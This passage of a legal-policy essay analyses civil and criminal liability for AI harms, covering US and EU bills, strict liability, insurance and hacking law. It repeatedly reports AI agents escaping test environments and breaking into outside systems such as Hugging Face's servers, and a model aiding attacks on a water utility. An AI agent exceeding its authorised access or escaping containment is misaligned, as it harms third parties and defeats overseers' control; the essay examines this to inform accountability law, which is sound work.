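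The Future of Life Institute approaches this problem differently in its Frontier AI Product Liability Act, which would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. State courts would apply their existing rules on defects and also consider a list of factors, including whether a person could realistically have understood the model's actions and stopped them in time. For a model working under human supervision, that would require live monitoring and a way to intervene. A stop button that nobody could use in practice would not protect the developer from liability. Courts would also consider security measures and how thorough and independent the testing was.

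This list suits agents better than the search for an alternative design does. OpenAI's decision not to run its monitoring system on the hacking tests would count heavily under it. But the list is long and open-ended, so a developer could satisfy most of it and still not know whether its model was defective.

### Deployers, claimants and past harm

Under the AI LEAD Act, a shop that puts a developer's chatbot on its website would usually avoid liability. It would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss any deployer that did neither and asks to be dismissed.

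The deployer would be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little from a bankrupt company. A business that builds on a free model from a foreign developer with no American assets could therefore have to pay for the developer's mistakes. This seems likely to push cautious businesses towards large American suppliers.

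The bill gives the right to sue to the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. This list omits companies, although the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A court could resolve the conflict either way, but the list is in the clause that grants the right to sue. As a company, Hugging Face might therefore have no claim, even though the bill counts financial injury as harm.

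The bill would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and the period would not run while a claimant was under 18. A contributor to the National Law Review sees possible problems with fairness and due process (the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary treatment).

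The clause would probably survive a court challenge, because the Supreme Court has let Congress impose civil liability for past conduct when it does so clearly and for a rational purpose. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), for example, it upheld a law that made coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. But a new rule cannot make an old chatbot safer, so compensation is the only justification for this clause. The institute's product bill is more cautious and covers only harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the model is older.

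### Europe's two directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products, but a substantial update can bring an older model under the new rules.

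A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or propose a better design. Courts consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release. For the chatbot with no suicide detector, a European court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect from such a product. A rival's working detector would be useful evidence, but the claimant could win without it.

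Developers can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough that the developer did not know about the defect. Member states may withhold this defence under certain conditions. The defence could matter a good deal for AI, because researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

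Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it. Covered harm includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Lost trade alone is not covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for that product.

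It is less clear whether the directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's words. Its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is likewise only information. The claimant could answer that the software is defective because it lacks adequate safeguards, much as Garcia argued in Florida.

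The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims and would have made it easier for victims to prove their case under national law. It would have helped people and companies with losses outside the product rules, such as a job applicant unlawfully rejected by a hiring system. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claimants with such losses now depend on each member state's negligence rules.

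### Any injury to a user

New Jersey's A5607 goes further than either the AI LEAD Act or the European directive. It would require providers to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care and had not supplied the chatbot to the user directly. The bill covers companion, customer-service and general-purpose chatbots, and it applies to both developers and businesses that make a chatbot available. It would also limit the use and storage of chat logs. Breaches of its specific requirements could bring civil penalties of $5,000 each, and users could sue for actual damages and legal fees.

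Three members of the state Assembly introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later, a public safety committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November.

The liability rule comes from EPIC's model bill for legislatures. Illinois also has a version, the General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), or HB5044. It uses almost the same words about preventing injury, but its official synopsis adds that chatbots are products for strict liability "as other product liability actions". A court could read that phrase as keeping the usual defect requirement. HB5044 has stalled since the House sent it back to the Rules Committee in March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026).

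NetChoice argues that HB5044 removes fault and creates "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It also objects that the bill does not define when a provider has caused an injury through its chatbot, which leaves the effect of a user's own misuse unclear. These are fair criticisms of the wording. If a man sprained his ankle while following a chatbot's running plan, a literal reader could say that using the chatbot caused the injury, because he would not have gone running without the plan.

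Judges would probably avoid that result. They normally require a close connection between the conduct and the harm, and they could read the word "product" as implying the traditional requirement of a defect. But the company would have to litigate first, and a small firm with a bought-in chatbot may not be able to afford that. Lawmakers could solve most of the problem by stating that the injury must result from something unsafe in the chatbot. A family could still win without showing what the developer did wrong.

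A5607 is also narrow in that it protects only users, so it would not help Hugging Face, the women whose photographs others gave to Grok, or the people shot at Florida State University. Another New Jersey bill that Giella describes, A5090, is milder. Companies that offer generative AI would owe $20,000 each time they failed to stop certain kinds of harm, such as offences involving children, but a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

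### Catastrophes, with no defect to prove

Tort law already imposes strict liability for especially dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was, because debris may land in the wrong place even when everyone does the job properly. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that the most powerful AI systems belong in the same class.

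The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would write this into law. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful, an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would then be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm the model caused. The bill sets four thresholds, and reaching one is enough:

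- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill would count all deaths and injuries caused by a developer's models over twelve months, even if they came from separate events. It would apply if claimants could prove that one company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, so it would cover more than the bioweapons and sabotage that its supporters usually mention.

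The thresholds also mean that after 99 deaths the families would have no claim under the bill and would have to rely on other law, while one more death could give all of them a claim. If the deaths occurred separately, each family might have to prove dozens of other families' cases as well as its own. A gradual rule, such as a lower burden of proof as the harm grows, would avoid this but would be harder to apply.

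Only developers that control a frontier model and have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run would be liable. Deployers, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users would be exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer, though other laws would still apply to them. If several developers contributed to one model, they would be jointly and severally liable.

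A separate rule would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the released model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of the release. Suppose a company publishes a model on 1 March 2027, and a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the altered copy to disable a power grid. Under this rule, the company would be liable if the attack happened in February 2032 but not if it happened in April 2032. Victims could sue up to six years after they discovered the injury, so a claim might come long after the five years had ended.

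This limit addresses the objection that the institute's product bill leaves open-weight developers exposed indefinitely. However, the general rule for frontier models has no time limit and no foreseeability requirement. If courts apply only the special rule to open-weight models, their developers would face less liability than companies that keep their models on their own servers, even though a published model cannot be recalled. The bill also applies the open-weight rule to a "high-capability AI model", a term it never defines. Legislators would need to fix both problems.

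The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for dropping the defect requirement: the risk remains high even with safeguards, and victims cannot prove what went wrong inside a laboratory they cannot see.

Without a statute, courts might not accept the comparison with blasting. For strict liability, they usually require that the activity is uncommon and that it remains seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car, because careful handling would have prevented the leak. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's break-ins were a matter for negligence, since the company believes a properly sealed test environment would have prevented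 them. The comparison is more convincing for a published model that could help someone build a weapon, because the developer cannot make every later user careful.

### Ohm's proposal

Paul Ohm proposed a much lower threshold to the Senate. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death, according to LaCasse. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Ohm also included damage to critical infrastructure.

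Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and one patient dies. Under the AI LEAD Act, the family would have to prove a defect. New Jersey's bill would not apply, because the patient was not using a chatbot. The institute's catastrophe bill would not cover a single death unless the shutdown also counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Ohm's rule would cover the family without any of these conditions, but it would also make the deployer strictly liable, which is harder to justify if the deployer could not test the model.

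Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI had earlier suggested to senators that strict liability should depend on the type of harm. It would apply to attacks on critical infrastructure and to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This approach avoids setting an arbitrary number of victims, but it would not cover an AI agent that does comparable damage in some other way.

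According to Liu, Hawley told the same hearing "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. The agent bill he has announced would instead make companies liable for reckless design, Roll Call reported, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence.

### What strict liability changes

In the earlier example, a $200,000 isolation check cut the chance of a $30 million break-in from 2% to 0.5%. Negligence law requires the check, but the victims bear the remaining expected loss of $150,000 per test. Under strict liability, the developer pays $30 million about once in every 200 tests, so each test costs it $350,000 on average, including the check.

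The developer would buy the same check under both rules. Without the check, strict liability would cost it $600,000 per test. The number of tests it runs would differ between the two rules. Suppose it is considering five tests, and some would give it more useful results than others.

| Test | Value to the developer | Gain under negligence | Gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900,000 | $700,000 | $550,000 |
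| B | $600,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| C | $400,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| D | $300,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| E | $250,000 | $50,000 | −$100,000 |

The developer runs all five tests under negligence but only A, B and C under strict liability. Tests D and E would have earned it $150,000 while exposing other people to an expected loss of $300,000.

A negligence court would probably miss this. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the analogy of a driver who runs someone over in a large car. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so big. A LawAI commentary makes the argument in economic terms, saying that companies do too much of an activity when others bear part of its cost.

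The calculation assumes that all the benefits of a test go to the developer. Suppose tests D and E each also gave the public $200,000 in safety benefits by revealing dangerous skills that the developer could then restrain. Both tests would be worth doing, but strict liability would stop them. Ramakrishnan discusses such externalised benefits as a separate issue in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article on negligence and its alternatives.

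This matters for the summer's incidents because the agents escaped during tests meant to measure how dangerous they were. A rule that raised the cost of testing but not of release would encourage companies to test models less before releasing them. Strict liability for released models would reduce this problem by giving developers a reason to find the dangers before release.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would not have known to require. If an engineer finds a way to lower the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.2% for $50,000, the developer saves $90,000 in expected damages. Under negligence, the developer saves nothing if no jury would have considered the new method part of reasonable care.

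The effect of strict liability depends on which losses the law recognises. If nobody can sue over the $21 million of lost trade in the earlier example, the developer still saves money by skipping the check. For purely financial harm, a broader definition of loss may therefore be more useful than a stricter standard of liability.

### Whether liability slows innovation

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* claims that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI because companies would spend more time and money on making their tools safe before release. The article gives no data, and the best evidence, which comes from other industries, is mixed.

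In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' research spending in the early 1980s with their liability insurance costs, which they used to measure expected liability. Both were calculated as a share of sales. Higher liability costs went with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability increased research spending by about 15%.

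The effect was larger for research on products than for research on production methods, which makes sense if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But the study compares firms that may have differed in other ways. An industry with many new products, for example, might both spend more on research and attract more lawsuits. The study adjusted for some differences but could not assign liability costs at random.

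*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, uses lawsuits over medical implants as a natural experiment. Around 1990, faulty jaw implants and silicone breast implants led to thousands of lawsuits. Vitek, which made the jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on its defence. It and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, since those sales were a tiny part of their business.

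Galasso and Luo found that after 1990, patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The companies that supplied implant materials did not significantly change their patenting of polymers, so the harm to innovation fell on the companies that needed the materials. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from liability suits over implants.

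This is strong evidence that liability can stop useful work, and it suggests the danger is greatest when a supplier earns little from a risky use and can leave the market. A cloud company or a seller of training data might leave, and the institute's catastrophe bill sensibly exempts both. A developer that gives its model away may also earn little from any particular use, but the bill does not exempt it. A company whose main business is selling access to its own models is much less likely to leave.

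By contrast, Galasso and Luo's earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that patents for medical devices fell when American states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability for malpractice. The likely reason is that doctors who worry about lawsuits want safer equipment. Deployers who could be sued over an agent's mistakes might similarly pay more for a model that makes fewer of them.

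None of these studies is about AI. Patents are a poor measure of progress in a field where companies keep many of their methods secret, and a new model can spread much faster than a new implant. Still, this evidence contradicts the blanket claim that liability stifles innovation. Moderate, predictable costs seem compatible with more research, but open-ended costs for minor suppliers can do serious damage.

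### Insurers and losses too large to pay

Insurance can replace an occasional $30 million bill with a regular premium. It could also improve safety if insurers charged less for tests with proper isolation and monitoring. Both benefits depend on insurers being willing to sell cover, and the evidence that they are is mixed.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Munich Re, however, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

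Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims from which to calculate a premium, and partly because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss from an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and rarely more than $13 million. If one flaw makes every copy of the agent fail at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion available at all times.

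AI developers are also hard to insure. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Either amount would be small compared with the damage that the institute's catastrophe bill is meant to address.

Strict liability loses its effect beyond the amount a company can pay. For example, a developer with $1 billion in assets and no insurance might have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $20 million precaution that lowered the chance to 0.2% would reduce total expected losses by $80 million. But because the developer can lose no more than $1 billion, its own expected losses would fall by only $8 million, so it would skip the precaution. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses.

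Lawmakers could require AI developers to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. The American rules for nuclear power offer a model on a larger scale. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage.

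A shared fund would give AI developers a financial interest in one another's safety. It would also require them to know how safe the others are, but models are far harder to inspect than nuclear reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which draws on nuclear energy among other fields, argues that secrecy around testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish. It proposes starting with detailed safety documentation.

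In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay extra for smaller incidents that could have been disasters. In the example above, the developer could not pay $9 billion of the possible loss. At a 1% chance, that is an expected shortfall of $90 million. If smaller incidents from the same cause had a 10% chance of happening, an extra charge of $900 million for each one would make up the shortfall, and the developer could just afford it.

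That could make the Hugging Face incident very expensive for OpenAI, but American courts could hardly order such a large award under present law. They normally award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. A legislature could instead set civil penalties for near misses. The institute's catastrophe bill includes civil penalties, but only for harm that has reached one of its thresholds.

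## Crime and intent

In a criminal case, a prosecutor normally has to prove a guilty state of mind, known as *mens rea* or scienter, as well as a harmful act. What people at the company were thinking therefore often decides the outcome, whereas it is irrelevant under strict liability. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* says scienter separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most cases, and warns that AI agents will raise hard questions for courts about the people behind them.

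The requirement exists because a conviction marks someone as a wrongdoer and can put that person in prison, and few people think an honest mistake deserves either. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The statute did not mention intent, but the Court read the requirement into it.

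Many American statutes use the four states of mind that the American Law Institute defined in its 1962 Model Penal Code. The invented examples below concern a manager who runs hacking tests at an AI company.

| State of mind | Meaning | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting the result | Tells the agents to break into a competitor's server |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Has nothing against the competitor, but starts a test that engineers say is bound to break into its server |
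| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk | Reads and understands a report that agents have been reaching the internet, and restarts the tests anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never opens the report |

Under the Code, a person is reckless or negligent only if their conduct also fell far short of ordinary standards. Criminal negligence is therefore usually worse than the carelessness for which a company pays damages, although some statutes also punish ordinary carelessness.

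### What the main hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986, contains several offences. Three of them might fit a break-in by AI agents:

1. Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or going beyond the access one has, and obtaining information. A first offender normally faces up to one year in prison, or five if the purpose was, for example, private financial gain.
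2. Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage. The maximum is again one year, or five if the offender caused serious damage recklessly.
3. Knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. The maximum is ten years if the damage is serious.

The second offence requires intentional access but not intentional damage. The difference goes back to Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage.

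In 1986, Congress changed the law's wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who access someone else's files by accident.

According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors also need evidence that the accused knew at the time why the access was unauthorised. The article presents this requirement as part of the law, but it comes from the Justice Department's charging policy, which the department wrote for its own prosecutors and can change.

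The Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction, though the losses must usually reach $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and revenue lost while a service is down. For a business that an agent has shut down, this is much better than ordinary negligence law, which often provides no compensation for purely financial harm.

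But the claimant must still prove a violation, including the defendant's state of mind, though only on the balance of probabilities. The Act also bars suits for negligent software design, and a company sued over a badly designed agent would surely rely on that clause.

### The Hugging Face incident, element by element

Most of the elements are easy to show. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers without permission and obtained private data. The Act defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file might not qualify as damage, but taking over a server that the owner then has to rebuild very probably does. The cost of outside forensic specialists alone would almost certainly exceed $5,000.

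Under the Act, the violator must be a person, which includes a company. For some agents, that person is hard to identify. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) discussed *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, and concluded that much may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other party's server. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it is the only realistic defendant.

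The criminal case against OpenAI fails on intent. Nobody at the company told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or, as far as is known, wanted them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Sokhansanj (2026) similarly argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. For the same reason, legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits to rest mainly on negligence.

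This gap affects only break-ins that no human intended. At the Senate hearing of 30 September, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI model that had guided attackers towards a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its credentials. The attackers meant to break in, so the Act applies to them as it would if they had used an ordinary hacking program. The model's developer would be harder to prosecute, because helping with a crime is generally an offence only if the helper intended to help.

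The day before the hearing, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under a state law instead, alleging that the company broke the state's computer-access law in the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission and is not asking for damages, Liu reported. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's statute mostly requires that the defendant acted knowingly, which is a little easier to prove than intent. However, it gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, so the group may need another legal basis for its claim.

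### Whether a company knows after the first break-in

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the company behind the first incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, another one is at least "knowing".

This argument is persuasive as a matter of fairness, but it fits the legal definition of knowledge poorly. Knowledge means practical certainty about a result, and a company can know that agents sometimes break out without being practically certain that a particular test will end in a break-in. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 47,000 ended in a break-in. However, a company that repeated all 141,006 runs under the same conditions would expect three more break-ins, with about a 95% chance of at least one. Whether the company "knows" therefore depends on whether a court looks at one run or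 at the whole programme. Courts rarely treat statistical certainty across a whole programme as criminal knowledge. For example, a firm that builds a long tunnel can be almost sure that some worker will be hurt, but nobody charges it with knowingly hurting him if it took proper precautions.

Even if Kajunju is right, knowledge may not be enough, because the federal offences of unauthorised access require intent. His argument would be stronger under a statute based on recklessness, because a company that has read about four break-ins and has not isolated its tests any better since is clearly disregarding a risk.

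It is also hard to say whose knowledge counts as the company's. One team at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, and other people restarted the tests in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, so that a bank could not escape a reporting law by dividing the information among departments. Other courts have resisted this approach, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it as proof of a guilty state of mind in a civil fraud case against a government contractor. Combining employees' knowledge also cannot create an intention that none of them had.

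### Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm illustrated the gap at the hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Imagining a human employee in the AI agent's place shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element, a guilty mind. An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried it out would have one. Since 1909, American law has held companies criminally responsible for offences that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. When an AI agent carries out the attack, there is no guilty employee whose crime a court could attribute to OpenAI.

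Ohm's own proposal for the Act was a civil remedy. LaCasse reported that Ohm suggested giving consumers a right to claim compensation from an AI agent's developer and deployer when the agent "commits a cyberattack".

The Act already allows civil suits, so the change would have to make a company liable for what its agent did, whatever anyone at the company intended. Congress would need to define "commits a cyberattack" by conduct alone, for instance as unauthorised access that causes loss. If the definition referred back to the existing offences, a claimant would again have to prove that someone had the necessary intent. Congress would also have to deal with the ban on suits over negligently designed software. Any person who suffers a loss can now sue, so limiting the right to "consumers" would exclude Hugging Face.

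### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Murphy want to extend both criminal and civil liability through their AI Agent Accountability Act. Reports differ on whether they have introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators "have introduced" the bill. Hawley's own news release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, only announced it. Roll Call called it "upcoming", and LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators planned to introduce it. The sponsor's account is the better evidence, so the bill had been announced but not yet introduced. Senator Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, which he introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

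The most detailed description of the Hawley-Murphy bill comes from a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It is a paraphrase in Chinese, and small differences in wording matter a great deal in criminal law. According to the report, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

- Someone who operates an AI agent would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
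- A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
- The federal attorney general and the state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the Act's hacking offences.

The standard for operators mixes knowledge with recklessness and has two possible readings. Suppose a marketing firm sets an agent to collect data about competitors, aware of a real chance that it will use stolen passwords. If the standard requires the firm to know that the agent will cause damage, the firm is not guilty. If it requires only that the firm knowingly deploy the agent and be reckless about the damage, the firm probably is guilty. Roll Call's description, that users would be liable for "reckless deployment", supports the second reading.

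Roll Call reported that the bill would make developers liable for reckless design. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, since it covers a developer that never thought about the risk. If the Taiwanese report is accurate, the bill goes further than the sponsors' talk of recklessness implies.

OpenAI could easily have been liable under that standard. It was testing how well its models could hack, so it knew that they might be able to. Every leading developer now knows the same about its own models, so the knowledge requirement would exclude hardly anyone. A case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The jury would be deciding much the same issue as in a civil negligence suit, but a conviction could lead to prison. OpenAI's decision not to run its monitoring system on the hacking tests would be the obvious evidence against it. Congress could not use a new law to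 punish the July incident, however, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

Giving state attorneys general a role in federal criminal cases would be unusual. Federal prosecutors normally bring those charges, and Congress more often lets the states file civil suits under federal law. The final wording may allow civil suits instead.

Murphy said that the companies' senior executives must also be punished and might go to prison. The reported provisions do not create a separate offence for executives. Under the usual rules, prosecutors would have to show that an executive personally took part in the offence with the required state of mind, which is difficult if someone several levels below them decided to restart the tests.

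Food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. If Murphy wants executives to face a serious risk of prison, the bill would probably need a similar rule.

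### The GUARD Act

Hawley had already proposed criminal penalties for chatbot companies in the GUARD Act, which he introduced with senators from both parties on 28 October 2025. A committee has since reported the bill to the full Senate, where it is No. 406 on the calendar, according to Bill Sponsor's *S. 3062* (2025). It is not law, but it has got further than the bill on agents.

As introduced, the bill would make it a crime to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risks soliciting minors for sexually explicit conduct. A similar offence would cover chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000 and no prison term. The bill would also ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Mollenkamp noted in *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety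 bill* that families would get no right to sue, although Hawley said he thought other means of enforcement were needed. NetChoice argued that the age checks would violate the First Amendment.

No employee chooses what a chatbot says to a particular child, so a prosecutor could almost never prove that someone intended it. The GUARD Act sensibly avoids this problem by requiring a guilty state of mind for the earlier decision to build the chatbot or put it on the market. The same approach would work for agents if the punishable act were the decision to start or continue a test.

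Requiring proof of recklessness can have the awkward side effect of making a company that tests its chatbot easier to prosecute than one that doesn't. Suppose one company's tests show that its chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of conversations with simulated teenagers, and it releases the chatbot anyway. A second company releases an equally dangerous chatbot without testing it. Prosecutors have a strong case against the first company because of its records, while the second can say that it never knew of the danger. Prosecutors could argue that the danger was so obvious that the second company must have been aware of it, but that is much harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

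### The arguments over criminal penalties

Several senators argued at the September hearing that civil and criminal liability together would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. The case for prison is that a company can treat a fine as a business cost, while an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. Federal law generally limits a company's fine to $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. If a break-in cost its victim $2 million, the maximum fine would be $4 million, a small sum for a leading AI developer.

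The threat of punishment deters people only if they believe it. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught has much more effect than the length of the sentence. Incidents are easy to detect once a company has published them, but convictions would remain uncertain because prosecutors have to find a person who understood the risk. That person may well be a mid-level manager of a testing team, and the executives who set the schedule and budget would have less to fear. A much higher fine, or civil damages that victims can win, might deter a large company more reliably.

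Punishing a developer for what it "should have known" raises a different difficulty. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threatening posts on Facebook, the Supreme Court ruled that a conviction could not be based on how a reasonable person would have understood the posts. Defendants are also entitled to fair warning of what is criminal, which may be hard to give while AI developers still disagree about how to contain an agent.

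Supporters can point out that Congress already punishes carelessness where many people could be harmed. Under the Clean Water Act, a federal court sent a railway supervisor in Alaska to prison for six months after a worker on his project hit an oil pipeline with a backhoe. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999, holding that ordinary negligence was enough. However, the Act treats a first negligent offence of this kind as a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of one year. Lawmakers could reasonably follow that pattern for AI agents, with damages or a modest penalty for negligence and long prison terms only for people who consciously took the risk.

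The most practical objection is that prosecutions could discourage companies from looking for problems and publishing what they find. Ohm's remark about a confession illustrates this risk. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing its own test runs, and if such a review could lead to prison for its engineers, its lawyers might advise against another. Prosecutors cannot demand the results of a review that nobody carried out, although they could demand existing logs, because companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination.

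The "should have known" standard partly answers this objection, because a developer could not protect itself by avoiding tests. Companies have also not been reliably open without the threat of prosecution, as OpenAI's silence about the German wiki showed. Congress could reduce the risk further by protecting careful testing. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy, which Bailey helped to develop, has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the hacking law. The department also usually declines to prosecute companies that promptly report their own offences, cooperate and repair the harm. A statute could give similar protection to a developer that tests its agents in a properly sealed environment and reports an escape at once, while still allowing the victim to sue.

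## Duties to report incidents, allow testing and keep a way to stop a model

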